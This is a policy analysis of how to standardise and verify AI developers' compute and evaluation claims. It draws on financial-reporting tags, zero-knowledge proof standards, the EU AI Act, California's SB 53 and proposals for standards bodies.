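Since 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to label the items in their financial statements with machine-readable tags from a common list, so that a program can compare the same item across thousands of reports. The list changes every year. Companies may create their own tags for items the list does not cover, but many also created tags for items it did cover, which made those items hard to compare. Automatic checks catch malformed files and some arithmetic errors, but they cannot detect when a plausible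 amount has the wrong tag.

European rules reduce the first problem by requiring each company-specific tag to have an "anchor", a link to the closest broader item on the common list. Itemised compute reports could use the same method. If a developer invents a training method that is not on the list, it could add an item under "private training data" or "weight updates", and each country would apply the weight of the broader item until the list includes the new method.

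### Devices that recur

| Device | Where it exists | Equivalent for an AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Default inclusion | Leases since 2019 | A job counts unless a rule exempts it |
| Dual reporting | Purchased electricity | Totals with and without a disputed item |
| Itemisation | Emission scopes, accounting tags | A separate commitment for each activity |
| Reference tests | Cryptographic modules, MLPerf | Job lists with known totals, including lists that must fail |
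| Scheduled revision | The yearly list of accounting tags | A dated version, with a rule for older proofs |

Dual reporting is the easiest of these to negotiate because neither side has to give up its definition. It can inform readers, but it cannot establish whether a developer has broken a limit. A law that adopts it still has to specify which total the limit applies to, or companies will choose for themselves, as they did with electricity.

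Default inclusion does the most to prevent gaming, but it makes the drafters responsible for every exemption. Reference tests take few resources and catch many mistakes, but the history of Dual_EC_DRBG shows that an implementation can follow its specification faithfully and still have the specification's flaws. None of the five methods can detect an undeclared plant or data centre.

### Standards for proof systems

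A standard for proof systems specifies how to construct and check a proof and how secure it has to be, while a standard for claims specifies the relation to be proved, for example by stating which jobs count toward a compute total. Work on the cryptography is much further along than work on the claims.

NIST follows zero-knowledge proofs with a view to future standards. From 2019 to 2024 it worked with ZKProof, a community initiative that writes open reference material about these proofs. NIST's current call for schemes that divide a cryptographic task among several parties also invites proofs of knowledge, and researchers submitted previews in 2026. NIST is interested in relations that concern cryptographic keys. In one of its examples, the public input is a number N, the witness is two secret primes whose product is N, and the prover shows that N is a valid RSA signing key. NIST can define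 this relation exactly, since a federal standard already defines a valid key, but no comparable document defines a valid compute total.

NIST has been cautious even about the cryptography. Peralta (2023), in *NIST's Views on Standardization of Advanced Cryptography*, pointed out that the agency had previously standardised only basic functions, such as encryption and digital signatures, and that going further would have consequences beyond NIST. For more than two decades, NIST has written standards only after a public process that seeks consensus.

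The international standard ISO/IEC 27565, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (February 2026), gives guidelines on using zero-knowledge proofs to protect personal data. It defines soundness and completeness and describes the roles of prover and verifier, so a claim specification could borrow its vocabulary. Its business examples include age verification, auctions and central bank digital currencies, but no claims about AI models.

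Someone proving that they are over 18 can rely on a passport, which a trusted authority issued and which gives an unambiguous date of birth. ISO/IEC therefore devotes part of its guidance to authoritative documents and to the bodies that issue or verify personal attributes. No comparable authority certifies an AI developer's training jobs, and somebody would first have to define what it should certify.

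### Standards for what developers prove

In the United States, the closest work concerns evaluations. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. CAISI also asked commenters which common terms the field should standardise. In August, NIST followed with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft for a wider range of applications, which can differ considerably in their requirements and evaluation methods.

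The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the administration's effort to get people to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The centre published a draft on uplift studies under its new name on 24 November, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comments until 22 February. Readers of a specification written in 2026 could therefore see the same concept under two names, which is a small reason to define terms inside the specification.

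New tests are also appearing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a platform that will grade models on data that only NIST supplies. A developer claiming to have completed an evaluation could name one of these tests.

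Britain's plan is at an earlier stage. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, describes practices the institute considers urgent, especially because risks now arise during development. The institute wants to work with developers to establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements. It also belongs to the international network that wrote the guide to automated evaluation. According to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), that guide, completed in July, is the network's first best-practice document.

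The European Union has the clearest route from voluntary text to legal effect. Providers of general-purpose models can currently rely on the code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Under Article 40, European standards organisations can replace the code with a harmonised standard. A provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, so regulators start by assuming it meets the duties the standard covers. If the organisations turn down the Commission's request for a standard or fail to deliver a suitable text in time, Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications, which carry the same presumption.

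Both instruments cover providers' duties, including evaluation and documentation. The compute threshold for systemic risk falls under the Act's separate classification rules, so this route suits evaluation claims better than threshold claims. Article 53(5) is more promising for compute because it empowers the Commission to set out how providers measure and calculate the training resources in their technical files, to allow for "comparable and verifiable documentation". A legal act under that article could make a version of the counting rules in the Commission's guidelines binding, though programmers would still need the formula and test cases.

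An industry initiative has chosen a format closer to a claim specification. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, launched the Appia Foundation in June to turn international standards into criteria that an assessor can check. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, by OpenAI, one of the founding companies, describes the planned specifications as open and modular and lists what an evaluation report should disclose: the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results.

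Disclosure alone will not make results comparable, because two evaluators could disclose all five items and still treat time-outs differently. But a body that already writes criteria for assessors could add a relation and a set of test cases to each criterion. None of the American, British, European or industry plans described here includes a relation that a circuit could check, and the work on proof systems does not define governance claims.

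### Who should write the definitions

Developers know best what happens in a training run, and several of them want to lead the setting of standards. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that the three companies are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. In a policy statement, OpenAI promises to build a voluntary effort "with or without government support".

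In the American model, the SEC supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokers' body, and has to approve most changes to its rules. A voluntary copy would lack such a supervisor, so AI companies could set both the inclusion rule and the penalty for breaking it. The same few firms also take part in many of the existing forums. OpenAI, for example, lists its participation in the ISO/IEC committee on AI, a NIST-led consortium, the Frontier Model Forum and several other groups.

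California's SB 53 shows how a definition can change under pressure. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators amended the bill several times to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Each change made the law narrower or harder to adjust, though this does not prove that the original bill was better.

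Giving the task to a government does not guarantee independence either. Executive Order 14409 (2026) creates a classified assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The Federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises the present reliance on evaluations by companies themselves or by assessors they select.

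A related dispute concerns secrecy. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for public, standardised testing tools so that people outside government and the companies can interpret the results. Developers can train on a public test more easily, which supports NIST's use of exclusive data. But only the questions need to stay secret, and the parties can still publish the scoring rule and the relation. Classifying the rule itself is more damaging, because nobody outside the agency could then tell what an accepted proof means.

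An independent author also needs access to evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed this among the gaps in British policy, along with the lack of independent verification of safety claims (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). An institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access can write a useful guide, but it may hesitate to write a rule that a major developer dislikes.

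A sensible division of work would let developers help draft the rule and supply difficult cases, while a public body with no stake in the verdicts decides the text and publishes its reasons. A separate body would verify proofs. Developers' objections should also be public, because readers can better judge an argument about whether a teacher model contributes to its student if they know which companies own large unreleased teacher models.

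### Whether to wait

The strongest reason to wait is that nobody yet knows which quantities will matter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too soon may entrench ineffective rules, and those who act too late may leave society exposed to serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* supports caution, calling the science of measuring AI safety relatively immature.

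Lease accounting offers some support for this argument. The 90% test, introduced in 1976, stayed in use after it had stopped being useful because companies, auditors and banks had built their contracts around it. A compute definition could become just as hard to change once developers have designed clusters and training methods to fit it.

Ziosi and colleagues answer the dilemma with a law that collects evidence. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose information. According to the report, the law also empowers public bodies to verify developers' claims. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues instead that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.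 Common definitions would help in either case, because future lawmakers can learn little from several developers' evidence if each developer has measured something different.

Legislatures write definitions even when standards bodies wait. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that uses spending instead of training compute, covering any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. With five or ten more such laws, developers would face a different test in each state. The foundation, which generally favours limited regulation, proposes that states align their definitions of "frontier" with the same national and international standards. This suggests that a common definition can appeal to people who want less regulation as well as those who want more.

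The parties can also separate a definition from the number attached to it. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a legal institute's comments on proposals for California, warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. In related comments, LawAI expects any threshold to eventually cover too much or too little, and possibly both. It also predicted that California would omit a way to update the rules unless somebody championed one. SB 53 retains only an annual report. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California's Department of Technology must advise from 2027 on whether the thresholds are still appropriate. The legislature would then have to make any changes.

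Scheduled review is weaker than scheduled revision because a report can sit unread, whereas the yearly list of accounting tags takes effect unless somebody intervenes. A standards body could give each version of a claim specification an expiry date and let the expiring version continue for a short, fixed period if members cannot agree on a successor. Most people would want elected legislators or an accountable regulator to keep the final say over the number itself, which determines how strict a law is.

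The other main objection is that developers can game a precise rule. Analysts at Brookings report a worry that SB 53's threshold creates a "regulatory cliff", where a small increase in size brings a large increase in duties. Developers know exactly where to stop under a precise rule, as they did with the 90% test for leases. But a vague rule is no safer, because a developer near the limit can adopt the most favourable reading and prove its claim under that reading. Default inclusion leaves fewer loopholes, and legislators can make the increase in duties more gradual by phasing them in over a range of totals.

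Peralta suggests that in fields too young for a standard, a public process can first produce trusted reference material, which is useful even if no standard follows. For compute, a neutral body could now publish an inclusion rule, reference code and a set of example job lists, without requiring anyone to use them. Developers could run the code on records of past training runs and report where two readings of the rule gave different totals. A working proof of concept for frontier training is projected for about mid-2029, which leaves time for several rounds of these trials before anyone has to build a circuit based on the result.

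Standards bodies have less time to settle definitions for evaluations, because developers can already prove or attest simple test results. A benchmark score with a proof attached will look more authoritative than the same score in a press release, even if the developer chose the scoring rule. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements. Until a public body supplies them, the first companies to publish proofs will decide what "completed" and "passed" usually mean. Later companies will have a commercial reason to copy the definitions that are easiest to meet.
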